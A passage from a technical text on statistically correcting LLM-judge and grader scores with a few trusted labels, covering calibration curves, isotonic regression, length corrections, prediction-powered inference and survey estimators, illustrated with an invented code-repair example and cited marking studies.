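Trusted labels contain errors too, and these make a grader look more compressed than it is. If a label is the true value plus classical error, the slope of score on label is the slope of score on true value multiplied by the labels' reliability ratio. If two markers have equally large, independent errors of this kind, the correlation between their marks equals that ratio.

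The marking study cites earlier research in which correlations between human markers were as high as 0.93 for compulsory psychology units and ranged from 0.47 to 0.72 for university examination answers. With a correlation of 0.72, a grader that was exactly right about every assignment would have a slope of only 0.72 against one marker's marks. If that marker scored an assignment 15 points below the mean, the grader would on average score it about 11 points below the mean, and would appear to have overrated it by about 4. A second human marker, as noisy as the first, would also have a slope of 0.72, so each marker's scores would look compressed when compared with the other's.

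Dividing a measured slope by the reliability ratio removes this effect. The weighted average of the three models had a slope of 0.27 across all test assignments.

| Assumed reliability of staff marks | Estimated slope against error-free marks |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.29 |
| 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 0.47 | 0.57 |

Noise in the staff marks could therefore explain a good part of the apparent compression, but probably not all of it, because that would require a reliability as low as 0.27. Staff had also moderated the marks, which probably made them more reliable than one marker's first judgment, so the last row probably overcorrects.

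Noise in the labels doesn't affect the slope of true value on score in the same way if the label errors are independent of the scores. Such errors leave the covariance of score and label unchanged on average, so the slope also stays the same on average. The estimate is less precise, however, so a correction needs more labels. If the markers and the models make the same mistakes, such as overrating fluent but shallow essays, the label errors aren't independent of the scores, and they bias the slope.

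Medical researchers ran into the same problem when comparing instruments. In *Comparing methods of measurement*, Bland and Altman (1995) warn that plotting the difference between two methods against the standard method will always seem to show that the difference depends on size, even when it doesn't. They recommend plotting the difference against the average of the two measurements. This works well for two equally noisy instruments, because the covariance between the difference and the average is half the difference between the two variances, which is zero when the variances are equal.

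For graders, it is less natural to plot the gap against the average of the score and the true value. If a grader is right on average at every score, its scores have a narrower spread than the true values, so this plot still slopes. For the corrected repair-time grader, the gap rises by 2.0 minutes for every 10 minutes of true repair time and by 1.1 minutes for every 10 minutes of the average. The slope disappears only when we plot the gap against the score.

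### A check with two raters

Sunkavalli's test on the English essays removes the effect of label noise by using the first rater's scores to group the essays and the second rater's to measure errors. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.77, low enough for noise to make even a perfect judge's scores look compressed.

The essays that the first rater placed in the lowest group include some scored too harshly, so the group's true mean is higher than the first rater's mean score. The second rater's errors did not affect which essays were in the group, so they should average out, and the second rater's mean score is a fair estimate of the group's true mean. The method would miss errors that both raters share.

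Sunkavalli also ran a placebo test by comparing the first rater with the second across the same groups. Regression to the mean should make the first rater appear to exaggerate differences. As expected, the placebo slope had the opposite sign to the judges' slope on the two sets where the judges compressed the scale, so the grouping alone can't explain that compression.

The check estimates how errors vary with true quality, so it doesn't settle whether to stretch the judges' scores. A judge with pure Berkson error would look compressed even though its scores need no stretching. The long narrative essays give a clearer answer, because the judges were relatively generous to strong work there. If the slope of score on true value is above 1, the slope of true value on score must be below r², since the two slopes multiply to r², the squared correlation. The right correction for such a judge is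 to shrink the scores.

### Choosing a grouping

Correcting a score requires grouping outputs by score. A lecturer who has only a machine mark can't use the finding that first-class assignments were marked 12 points too low, because they don't know whether the assignment deserves a First.

Grouping outputs by true value shows who is harmed by the errors. The students who wrote those first-class assignments lost 12 points on average, and part of that loss would remain even if the marks were right on average at every score. In a safety check, grouping by true value shows missed cases, which matter to people at risk, and grouping by score shows false alarms, which matter to whoever has to follow up the warnings. In the comparison of GPT-4o with clinicians on suicide risk, the model missed about 20% of the cases that clinicians rated as high-harm, and 18% of its own high-harm ratings were too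 high.

A correction can reduce errors under one grouping and increase them under the other. For example, when staff at Manchester Metropolitan marked students' assignments 20 points above average, the machine marks put them about 4 points above average. The least-squares correction would lower this to 3, although it makes the marks slightly more accurate overall. Matching the spread would raise it to about 8 but increase errors for students in general. These students would still be 12 points short of the staff's marks, and closing that gap without adding more error requires a grader that is better at recognising strong work.

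## Fitting a correction curve from a few trusted labels

A correction curve turns a proxy score into an estimate of the true value. The curve with the smallest expected squared error is the calibration curve, E[Y | S = s], the average true value at each score. People estimate it from outputs that have both a score and a trusted label, using methods that differ mainly in the curve shapes they allow. A rigid shape needs few labels but may fit badly, while a flexible one needs many, including at high scores, where labels are usually rare. We assume for now that the labelled outputs are a random sample.

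### Shifts, factors, lines and bins

The simplest correction is a constant shift, which adds the average gap on the labelled outputs to every score. It needs few labels because it estimates only one number. It fails if the average gap changes with the score.

A proportional factor multiplies every score by the same number, which suits a grader that is always too low by the same percentage. The factor can be the mean label divided by the mean score, the slope of a least-squares line through zero, or the average ratio of label to score over the labelled outputs. If the true relationship is proportional, all three estimate the same number. For the 10,000 invented code changes, they give 1.07, 1.20 and 0.96 (treating every change as if it had its band's mean score), which differ too much for any single factor to fit.

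The least-squares straight line uses the slope of true value on score, which the previous section derived, and gives this correction:

estimate = mean label + slope × (score − mean score)

For the invented changes, the line gives an estimated repair time of 1.34 × score − 4.7. A straight line fits poorly where the calibration curve bends, and it can give impossible answers near the ends of the range. This one predicts negative repair times for scores below 3.5.

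Binning makes no assumption about the overall shape of the correction curve. It sorts the labelled outputs into bands by score and uses the average label in each band as the estimate for every output in that band. The estimates jump at the edges of the bands, and they are unreliable in bands with few labels.

The table shows each correction fitted to all 10,000 changes. The last column gives the root mean squared error, which is the typical error for a single change.

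| Correction | Estimate at score 10 | At 40 | At 70 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 70 | 12.2 |
| Constant shift (+1.3) | 11.3 | 41.3 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| Proportional factor (1.07) | 10.7 | 43.0 | 75.2 | 11.7 |
| Straight line | 8.7 | 49.1 | 89.4 | 10.8 |
| Bins (the true means) | 9 | 46 | 94 | 10.7 |

For high scores, a straight line is more accurate than bins until there are about 1,000 labels. Bins look best with 10,000 labels, but almost nobody has that many. With 100 random labels, about five fall in the high band, and their average has a standard error of 18 minutes. The straight line also uses the other 95 labels, so its standard error at a score of 70 is only 11 minutes. The true relationship isn't a straight line, which adds a bias of 4.6 minutes and brings the line's typical error to 12 minutes.

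### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. It is useful when higher scores mean higher true values on average but the shape of the curve is unknown. The usual algorithm sorts the labelled outputs by score and works upwards. Whenever a true value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average. If that average is lower than the value before it, the algorithm extends the average back to include that value too.

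Here are the steps for six code changes:

| Score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True repair time | 9 | 24 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 96 |
| After pooling 30 and 15 | 9 | 24 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 60 | 96 |
| After adding 24 to the pool | 9 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 60 | 96 |

Pooling never changes the total, so the mean stays at 39 minutes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* relies on this property to keep the corrected scores right on average over the labelled outputs.

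Isotonic regression doesn't extrapolate, so a change with a score of 90 would get the same estimate as one with a score of 70, which is 96 minutes. The highest step is also biased upwards, because pooling raises the last label if it is unusually low but doesn't reduce it if it is unusually high. If the five high-band labels had different scores but the same true mean of 94 minutes, with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the estimate at the highest score would average about 113 minutes. Using a few wide bins at the top avoids most of this bias.

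In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study corrections to language models' confidence scores. They show that isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve, has a squared error that exceeds that of the best such curve by an amount that shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3) for n labelled prompts. Cutting this excess to a quarter takes eight times as many labels, whereas fitting a straight line takes four times as many if the true curve is straight. They also calculate the error from wrongly assuming that the curve never falls. If the true curve falls somewhere, perhaps because a grader gives its top scores to padded answers, isotonic regression flattens that part and loses real differences between the scores.

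### Weighting for uneven noise

Ordinary least squares gives every label the same weight, although the variance of the gap is 100 times higher in the high band than in the low band. With 100 random labels from the invented example, the five high-band labels account for about 95% of the sampling variance of the slope. The usual formula, which assumes even noise, gives the slope a standard error of 0.07, but the correct figure is 0.19. Robust standard errors allow for uneven noise without changing the line, but they are unreliable when so few labels account for most of the variance.

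Weighted least squares gives noisy labels less influence. It chooses the intercept a and slope b that minimise

sum of w × (Y − a − b × S)², where w = 1 / (variance of the noise at score S)

An analyst first fits an ordinary line, then estimates how the squared errors around it change with the score, and then refits the line with weights based on that estimate. With few labels, a simple rule such as "the standard deviation is proportional to the score" is safer than estimating a separate variance for each score band.

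Correct weights reduce the standard error at a score of 70 from 11 minutes to 6, but they also lower the estimate from 89 to 84 minutes, further from the true mean of 94. The bias grows because the calibration curve bends upwards and the weighted line mostly follows the low scores, where there is little noise. With 100 labels, the gain in precision roughly offsets the extra bias. With 1,000 labels, the weighted line has a typical error of 10 minutes at that score, compared with 6 for the ordinary line.

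### Fitting on a log scale

When the noise grows in proportion to size, taking logarithms can make it even. The model is

log Y = a + b × log S + noise

and ordinary least squares works well if the noise has about the same spread at every score. The logs require positive scores and labels, so faults that take no time to repair need separate treatment.

The difficulty comes when converting the estimates back to minutes. Suppose the noise is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.8 in natural logs. A typical error is then a factor of about 2.2, similar to the errors of METR's judge of coding time. Taking the exponential of the fitted line gives the median repair time, but the mean is higher because long overruns add more minutes than short repairs save. For normal noise with standard deviation σ,

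E[exp(noise)] = exp(σ² / 2)

With σ = 0.8, this is exp(0.32), or about 1.38. If the naive conversion gives 60 minutes, the estimated mean is 83. A team that budgeted 60 minutes each for 500 such repairs would be about 190 hours short. For a single repair, the true time is still equally likely to be more or less than 60 minutes.

*Smearing Estimate* (Duan, 1983) replaces the assumption of normality with an average over the observed errors. After fitting on the log scale, the method takes the exponential of each residual (the log of the label minus the fitted log) and averages these exponentials to get the multiplier. For example, residuals of −1.0, −0.5, 0, 0.4 and 1.1 have exponentials of 0.37, 0.61, 1.00, 1.49 and 3.00, which average 1.29. The largest residual supplies almost half of the total, so the multiplier is unstable with few labels. With 30 labels, however, its standard error is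 only about 0.12 if the noise is normal with σ = 0.8, which is close to the standard error of the multiplier from the normal formula.

Both multipliers assume that the spread of the log errors doesn't depend on the score. If σ is 0.4 for small faults and 0.8 for large ones, the multipliers should be 1.08 and 1.38, and a single pooled multiplier would overestimate small repairs and underestimate large ones. A generalised linear model with a log link avoids the conversion because it models the logarithm of the mean directly.

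### Errors that no curve can remove

A curve gives every output with the same score the same estimate, so it can't correct differences between those outputs. Dey and colleagues separate the mean squared error into three parts:

mean squared error = outcome noise + information hidden by the score + error in the curve

Their example is a model that reports 90% confidence in every answer but gets 80% right. All its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Lowering the reported confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 comes from information missing from the score, because someone who checked the units could predict every mistake.

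In the repair example, the error in the curve accounts for 35 of the 149 squared minutes of mean squared error, so even the perfect curve reduces the typical error only from 12.2 to 10.7 minutes. It is still useful because it removes a 24-minute bias from the high band.

Adding other visible features can recover some of the hidden information. *Causal Judge Evaluation* first fits a smooth function of the judge's score and the response length, then ranks the outputs by the result and applies isotonic regression to the ranks. The isotonic regression keeps the average right whatever model the first stage uses. The trusted labels in the paper's experiments come from GPT-5, not people.

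Labels from a stronger model are cheap, but a curve fitted to them reproduces some of their errors. Dey and colleagues show that if the errors average to zero at each score, their effect on the curve disappears as the number of labels grows. Adding labels doesn't remove errors that fail to cancel at a given score. For example, if GPT-5 underrates the most serious faults in the same way as the grader, a curve fitted to its labels won't correct that error.

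A correction can also make scores worse, so it is worth testing on labels that weren't used to fit it. Dey and colleagues propose a test that works like a series of bets. It starts with one unit of money and, for each labelled prompt, bets part of it that the corrected score has a smaller squared error than the original. The test adopts the correction if the money reaches 20 units, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if the correction doesn't reduce the error on average. With several candidate corrections, the threshold is 20 units multiplied by the number of candidates. In 47,400 replays, the test adopted a correction with lower held-out error 43% of the time, compared with 15% for an established alternative. The method needs true values with fixed limits, so a team using it for repair times would have to cap them.

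### Two correction experiments

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, the researchers fitted corrections on 153 assignments and tested them on the other 608. One added a constant to each model's marks. The other shifted and stretched the marks to match the mean and spread of the staff marks. These are the results for Claude:

| Correction | Mean absolute error | Weighted kappa |
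|---|---|---|
| None | 7.39 | 0.393 |
| Constant shift (+3.9 points) | 6.71 | 0.459 |
| Matching mean and spread | 7.58 | 0.491 |

The shift reduced the error by about 9%, or by 0.43 to 0.94 points allowing for sampling error. It reduced GPT's error by about 0.37 points but did not reliably improve Gemini, which started with the least bias. Stretching the marks made Claude's errors slightly larger than with no correction, because it also stretched the mistakes on individual assignments.

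Kappa rose anyway because it rewards a matching spread. When the mean marks are equal, the weighted kappa in this study is approximately

2 × r × k / (1 + k²)

where r is the correlation and k is the spread of the machine marks divided by the spread of the staff marks. For a given correlation, kappa is highest at k = 1, while the mean squared error is lowest at k = r. Unless the correlation is perfect, the two measures favour different corrections. For someone who wants the best estimate of each mark, the squared error is the better guide.

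Sunkavalli tested corrections on the Portuguese essays, fitting them to up to 100 human-scored essays (called anchors) and measuring the error on 400 others. The figures are root mean squared errors on the 1,000-point scale, averaged over the judges and 200 random splits.

| Correction | Anchors | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Constant shift | 10 | 167 |
| Constant shift | 30 | 162 |
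| Constant shift | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Matching percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchors achieved about two thirds of the reduction needed to reach the best result, 154, and 30 to 100 anchors achieved about four fifths. The difference between the shift and the line was too small to be reliable. Most of what remained was disagreement about particular essays, which neither correction can remove.

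Matching percentiles gives an essay at the judge's 80th percentile the human score at the 80th percentile, so it restores the spread. Sunkavalli attributes its poor result to overfitting, but the cost of restoring the spread explains it better. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and the judges' correlations with them averaged 0.515. The formulas used earlier for the university marks then predict an error of 154 for a least-squares line and 177 for scores stretched to match the human spread, even with unlimited anchors. (The paper calls its line "linear equating", a term that usually means matching the mean and spread, but an error of 154 fits least squares.)

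The experiment also tested a pass mark of 600 for Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges. Without correction, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed by the judge's. A shift based on 100 anchors reduced these wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so the share of wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%. Fitting a straight line instead did no better. For a pass-or-fail decision, any strictly increasing correction only moves the cutoff on the judge's original scale, so it can exchange wrongful fails for wrongful passes but can't improve the order of the essays. These tests were exploratory additions to a pre-registered study, and the large improvement came from one especially harsh judge.

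### Calibrating many groups at once

A curve that is right on average over all outputs can be wrong for groups within them, such as long and short answers, if the groups' errors cancel. Fitting a separate curve for each group works for a few large groups, but when groups overlap, there are soon too few labels to fit each curve.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tackles this with multicalibration, which requires the average error to be close to zero within every group and every band of confidence. The judge sees a prompt and two answers, and reports how confident it is that people would prefer the first. CallM then corrects this confidence in four steps:

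1. A language model converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content.
2. CallM subtracts one embedding from the other and reduces the result to between 4 and 32 numbers.
3. An algorithm uses decision trees to search these numbers and the judge's confidence for groups where the average error differs from zero.
4. It adjusts the confidence in those groups to fit the human preferences.

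Nobody has to name the groups in advance, but the method can miss a bias if the embeddings don't capture the pattern of errors. The researchers also tried giving the algorithm explicit information about position, length and whether an answer came from the judge's model family.

The main experiment used Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge on five datasets. On the largest, which has 73,900 comparisons about safety-related prompts, correction reduced the calibration error in the worst length group from 22.5% to 5.6%, or to 2.8% with the explicit information. It also raised the judge's agreement with people's choices from 63% to 69%. On the smallest dataset, which has 709 comparisons, the calibration error in the worst length group fell only from 16.2% to 13.5%.

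Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve, achieved much of CallM's improvement in overall prediction. On four of the five datasets, it achieved more than half of CallM's reduction in log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes most heavily. On the largest dataset, log loss fell from 0.73 to 0.63 with Platt scaling and to 0.57 with CallM. CallM's clearest advantage was in the worst groups, where it did better than Platt scaling in all 14 comparisons.

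CallM fitted its corrections to four fifths of each dataset, which came to between about 570 and 59,000 labelled comparisons. Its guarantees are weaker for rare groups, and it handles only choices between two answers. A team with 50 labels on a numerical scale would do better to fit a constant shift or a straight line.

### Correcting for length

With trusted labels, length can be another term in a straight-line correction:

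estimate = a + b × score + c × length

The labels determine c, so the correction removes only the part of the length effect that doesn't match true quality. If longer answers are better and the scores reflect this correctly, c should be close to zero.

Two methods from 2024 correct for length without trusted labels. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) take a large set of outputs scored by a reward model, fit a smooth curve of average reward against length, and subtract it from the rewards. An answer then scores well only if its reward is high for its length.

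Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answers to a baseline model's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

log-odds that the model wins = model effect + length effect + prompt effect

The length effect depends on how much longer one answer is than the other. Setting this effect to zero gives the predicted chance of a win if both answers were equally long. The average of these chances over the prompts is the length-controlled win rate.

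Without trusted labels, both methods have to treat the link between length and score as bias. The slopes of least-squares lines against length show what this assumes:

slope of score = slope of true value − slope of gap

Scores alone show how the score changes with length, but not how much of that change is grader error. Suppose scores rise by 10 points for every extra 100 words, while true quality rises by 6. Labelled outputs would show that scores rise 4 points more than quality per 100 words, which is the part to remove. Subtracting all 10 points would turn a preference for long answers into a penalty of 6 points per 100 words. That larger correction assumes that quality doesn't change with length, which is more reasonable for short factual answers than for tasks where a complete answer has to be long.

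Later work, including *Causal Judge Evaluation*, has used labels to make this distinction. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* compared its own corrections with length control. On the largest dataset, length control reduced the calibration error in the worst length group from 22.5% to 21.2%, while CallM achieved 5.6%. On RewardBench, length control reduced it from 13.1% to 7.6%, while CallM achieved 5.2%. The comparison somewhat favours CallM because CallM was fitted directly to human preferences, whereas Dubois and colleagues designed length control to compare models, not to estimate the preference in a single pair.

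### Uncertainty at high scores

A fitted curve estimates the average true value at each score, and the uncertainty in that estimate shrinks as labels accumulate. The true values of individual outputs also vary around the average, and more labels don't reduce that variation. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in the average, while a prediction interval also covers the variation around it.

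The table gives 95% intervals for the repair example with 100 random labels and a separate estimate for each band. The intervals assume normal noise and a sample whose means and standard deviations match the true values.

| Band | Labels | Estimated mean | Interval for the mean | Interval for one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 9 | 8 to 10 | 1 to 17 |
| Middle | 15 | 46 | 39 to 53 | 19 to 73 |
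| High | 5 | 94 | 44 to 144 | −28 to 216 |

The high band has the most noise and the fewest labels, so its intervals are by far the widest. The interval for its mean includes 70, the average uncorrected score, so these labels wouldn't reliably show that the high band needs a correction. The negative repair time suggests that the normal assumption fits badly there. An interval calculated on the log scale and converted back to minutes can't go below zero. With log-scale noise of 0.8, the 95% interval around a median of 60 minutes runs from about 13 to 288.

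A bootstrap can show the uncertainty in isotonic regression and other flexible curves. It draws a new sample of the labelled outputs with replacement, refits the curve, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the refitted values at each score gives the interval. If several outputs answer the same prompt, the bootstrap should resample whole prompts, because the errors on those outputs may be related. The interval can be badly misleading at scores with only a few labels, because the bootstrap can only reuse those labels.

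When every output gets an interval of the same width, good overall coverage can hide poor coverage in the high band. With the correct mean for each band, an interval of ±21 minutes would contain the true repair time for about 96% of all changes. It would contain nearly all of those in the low band but only 40% of those in the high band. Because the high band makes up just 5% of the changes, overall coverage could reach 95% even if every high-band interval missed the true repair time.

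Conformal prediction makes intervals without assuming normal noise. It fits the curve on one set of labels and measures the curve's errors on another. To make the interval width vary with the score, it divides each error by the estimated spread at that score. It then takes a high percentile of these scaled errors and multiplies it by the estimated spread at each new output's score to set the width of that output's interval. Coverage is still guaranteed only on average over all outputs.

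A guarantee for the high band alone requires labels from that band. An interval just wide enough to include the largest of n errors there covers the next high-band output with probability n / (n + 1). Five labels therefore support a guarantee of only 83%, and a 95% guarantee requires at least 19. Because the band holds 5% of outputs, a random sample would need about 380 labels to include 19 from the band, in addition to the labels used to fit the curve.

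## Correcting an average without modelling the grader's errors

A team that only needs an average doesn't need a correction curve. Suppose it wants the mean repair time of all 10,000 changes in the invented example and can get only 50 trusted labels. That is too few to fit a reliable curve at high scores, but the team only has to estimate the mean gap, which doesn't require knowing how the gap varies with the score.

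### The difference estimator

The team first averages the proxy scores of all 10,000 changes. It then picks 50 changes at random, gets trusted labels for them, and averages their gaps. The estimate is the sum of the two averages:

estimate = mean score of all outputs + mean gap in the labelled sample

The mean score is 17.5 minutes. If the sample has the same mean gap as the full set, the estimate is 17.5 + 1.3 = 18.8 minutes, which is the true mean. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. It is right on average over all the samples the team might have drawn:

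expected mean gap in the sample = mean gap of all outputs = true mean − mean score

expected estimate = mean score + (true mean − mean score) = true mean

The proof works for any pattern of errors, including compression, exaggeration and random scores. It requires every output to have the same chance of getting a label, so labelling only the changes that users complained about would make its first line false. It also requires the labels to be right on average.

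Any single sample can still be well off. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, gives the variance for n labels drawn from N outputs:

variance = (1 − n / N) × (variance of the gaps) / n

The gaps in the repair example have a standard deviation of 12.2 minutes, so 50 labels give a standard error of 1.7 minutes. The true repair times have a standard deviation of 24.2 minutes, so averaging the 50 labels alone would give 3.4 minutes. Using the grader's scores therefore halves the standard error, and matching that without the scores would take about four times as many labels.

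### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced this method to machine learning as prediction-powered inference (PPI). Mozer shows that for an average, the PPI formula is the same as the difference estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. PPI is more original for quantities other than means and totals. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that survey statisticians concentrated on those two, while most PPI papers deal with regression coefficients and other quantities.

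The difference estimator can be less precise than the labels alone if the grader is poor. The variance of the gap is

var(Y − S) = var(Y) − 2 × cov(S, Y) + var(S)

The variance of Y − S is smaller than var(Y) only if the slope of true value on score, cov(S, Y) / var(S), is more than 0.5. Below that, subtracting the scores adds more noise than it removes.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the scores an adjustable weight λ:

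estimate = mean label + λ × (mean score of all outputs − mean score of labelled outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. Any weight chosen in advance gives an unbiased estimate, because the two mean scores are equal on average. When the labelled outputs are a small random part of the whole set, the variance is lowest at

λ = cov(S, Y) / var(S)

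The best weight, λ, is again the slope of true value on score, and survey statisticians call the resulting estimator the generalised regression estimator. In the repair example the best weight is 1.34, which is above 1 because the grader's scores rise more slowly than the true repair times. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes λ as a number between 0 and 1, but enforcing that limit would reduce precision with a grader like this one.

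The weight also converts units. A difference between two raw rewards isn't in minutes, but multiplying it by λ turns it into minutes.

In practice the team has to estimate λ, usually from the same labels. This introduces a small bias, which disappears as the number of labels grows. Noise is a bigger problem, because with 50 random labels the estimate depends heavily on the two or three that fall in the high band. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a Python package that reduces this noise by pulling the estimated λ towards a more stable target.

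The team can also apply a correction curve to every score, average the results, and add the mean of the gaps that remain on the labelled outputs. A badly fitting curve then makes the average less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that the team measures the remaining gaps with labels it didn't use to fit the curve. If it uses the same labels for both, a flexible curve can fit them too closely and make the gaps look too small. Mozer describes a version called Cross-PPI that splits the labels to avoid this.

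Chen and colleagues simulated a grader that gave scores of 1, 2 or 3 to outputs whose true values followed a curve. The intervals for all the corrected estimates contained the true mean about as often as they should. But as the curve bent more sharply, plain PPI gave the widest intervals and flexible curves gave the narrowest.

### The ratio estimator

The ratio estimator, another method from survey sampling, multiplies the mean score by a factor:

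estimate = mean score of all outputs × (mean label / mean score of labelled outputs)

If the labelled sample matches the full set, the factor is 18.8 / 17.5, or about 1.07, and the estimate is again 18.8 minutes. The ratio estimator is slightly biased in small samples because its denominator varies from sample to sample, but the bias shrinks quickly as more labels are added.

This method is the best choice when true values are proportional to scores and the variance of the noise is too. Weighted least squares shows why. To fit Y = b × S with noise whose variance is proportional to S, each label gets the weight 1 / S, so

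b = sum of (1 / S) × S × Y / sum of (1 / S) × S² = sum of Y / sum of S

This is the ratio estimator's factor. In the repair example, the variance of the noise grows much faster than the mean score. The variance divided by the mean score is 1.6 in the low band, 3.6 in the middle band and 23 in the high band.

If the standard deviation grew in proportion to the score, weighted least squares would instead give the average of the individual ratios Y / S. This average is risky because it depends on the proportional model being right. In the repair example the average ratio is 0.96, which would give a mean of 16.8 minutes, and extra labels wouldn't bring that estimate closer to 18.8. The ratio of the means doesn't have this problem, but it needs scores with a meaningful zero, so it won't work on raw rewards.

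The table compares the methods on the repair example with 50 random labels. The last column gives the number of labels needed for the same precision without a grader. The figures come from large-sample formulas that leave out the error added by estimating λ or the curve. They also treat every change as having its band's mean score.

| Method | Standard error (minutes) | Equivalent labels without a grader |
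|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 3.42 | 50 |
| Difference estimator (PPI) | 1.72 | 198 |
| Ratio estimator | 1.65 | 215 |
| Best single weight (PPI++) | 1.53 | 250 |
| True calibration curve | 1.51 | 256 |

Most of the gain comes from using the grader's scores at all. The choice of method matters much less, even though this grader's errors are very uneven.

### Samples that miss the largest gaps

Uneven errors do affect how reliable the estimate is. The high band contains 5% of the changes but contributes about 72% of the variance of the gaps. A random sample of 50 includes only 2.5 of them on average, and the chance that it includes none is

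0.95^50 = 0.077

About 8% of samples include nothing from the high band. In those samples, the average correction is only 0.1 minutes, because the overestimates in the low band almost cancel the underestimates in the middle band. The estimate is about 17.6 minutes instead of 18.8.

These samples also make the estimate look more precise than it is. Without the high band, the gaps have a standard deviation of about 6.5 minutes instead of 12.2, so the usual 95% interval is 17.6 ± 1.8 instead of 18.8 ± 3.4. The narrow interval misses the true mean at least a quarter of the time.

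An interval based on the normal distribution is unreliable here because the error in the mean is skewed and related to the estimated standard error. A few large positive gaps raise both the mean and the standard error, so the lowest estimates tend to come with the narrowest intervals. With 50 labels and normal noise in each band, a rough calculation suggests that the 95% interval covers the true mean about 90% of the time, and nearly all the intervals that miss lie below it. A bootstrap doesn't solve this, and Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items because they were often wrong in simulations.

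The scores can give a warning. A sample without any high-band changes has a mean score of about 14.7, well below the 17.5 for all changes. PPI++ uses this difference. With λ estimated from the low and middle bands alone, it would be 1.23, and the estimate would be

14.84 + 1.23 × (17.5 − 14.74) = 18.25 minutes

This is closer to the truth than 17.6, but only because the high band roughly continues the trend of the other two. If the grader's errors suddenly got much worse above a score of 60, a sample without such scores couldn't reveal it.

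Rare, extreme errors are even harder to correct. Suppose one change in 1,000 also has a hidden fault that the grader underestimates by 2,000 minutes. These faults add 2 minutes to the true mean, but 95% of samples of 50 don't include any. The other 5% usually include one, which adds 40 minutes to the correction. The estimator is still unbiased, but it is nearly always a little too low and occasionally far too high.

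Keeping the chance of missing the high band below 1% takes 90 random labels. For a group that makes up 1% of outputs, it takes about 460. Deliberately labelling more of the high-scoring outputs takes fewer labels overall, but the formula then has to account for their greater chance of selection.

### When the correction does more harm than good

A correction removes bias but adds the sampling error of the labels. Darmon and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower mean squared error than the uncorrected average only if

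|bias of the mean score| > (standard deviation of the gaps) / √n

If the mean score is already unbiased, correcting it with plain PPI, which has no tuned weight, raises the mean squared error by the variance of the gaps between labels and scores divided by n. Here n is the number of labelled outputs. The proof assumes that these outputs are representative, and that they are either separate from the outputs used for the mean score or a small part of them.

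By this rule, 50 labels are too few in the repair example. The uncorrected average is 1.3 minutes too low, but the corrected average has a typical error of 1.7 minutes. Plain PPI needs at least 88 labels to do better than no correction, and PPI++ with the best weight needs about 70.

Darmon and colleagues therefore recommend checking for bias first and leaving an adequate proxy alone. But the check also relies on the labels. With a standard error of 1.7 minutes, 50 labels can't reliably distinguish a bias of 1.3 minutes from no bias, or from a bias of 4 minutes. The uncorrected average might be closer to the truth, but its usual interval accounts only for sampling error in the scores. That error is tiny with 10,000 scores, so the interval would run from about 17.2 to 17.8 minutes and miss the true mean. A team that has to report its uncertainty accurately therefore has good reason to correct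 the average anyway.

Arawjo's evalstats doesn't report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. This minimum is a judgment informed by simulations and by earlier evidence that PPI does poorly with very few labels. In the simulations, false positives were hardest to control at 15 labels without losing the ability to detect real effects. Some tasks need more than 15 labels. In the repair example, a random sample of 15 would include nothing from the high band 46% of the time.

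The simulations also led to a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation (r²) between its scores and human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor if it is below 0.2. For large samples, PPI++ multiplies the value of each label by 1 / (1 − r²), so these cutoffs correspond to gains of 67% and 25%. Using rank correlations as an approximation, the combined machine marks in the study of undergraduate assignments would have an r² of 0.46 at Cambridge, 0.23 at Nottingham and 0.15 at Manchester Metropolitan. The same set of models would therefore be worth using at Cambridge but too poor at Manchester Metropolitan.

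### Comparing two systems

A single correction for all outputs doesn't help compare two groups of them. Suppose two coding agents each wrote half of the 10,000 changes, and agent B's changes more often contain large faults.

| | Share in low, middle and high bands | Mean score | True mean | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90%, 10%, 0% | 13.0 | 12.7 | −0.3 |
| Agent B | 70%, 20%, 10% | 22.0 | 24.9 | +2.9 |
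| Both | 80%, 15%, 5% | 17.5 | 18.8 | +1.3 |

Faults in agent B's changes take 12.2 minutes longer to repair on average, but the difference between the average scores is only 9 minutes. Adding 1.3 minutes to both averages doesn't change that difference. Mozer shows that the bias of such a comparison is the difference between the two agents' mean scoring errors, here 3.2 minutes, and that extra labels don't reduce it.

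Correcting each agent's average with its own labels removes the bias but leaves fewer labels for each correction. With 25 labels for each agent, the difference has a standard error of 3.4 minutes, so this correction would be no more accurate than the pooled one. Its advantage is that the error shrinks as the team adds labels, with the standard error falling to 1.7 minutes at 100 labels for each agent.

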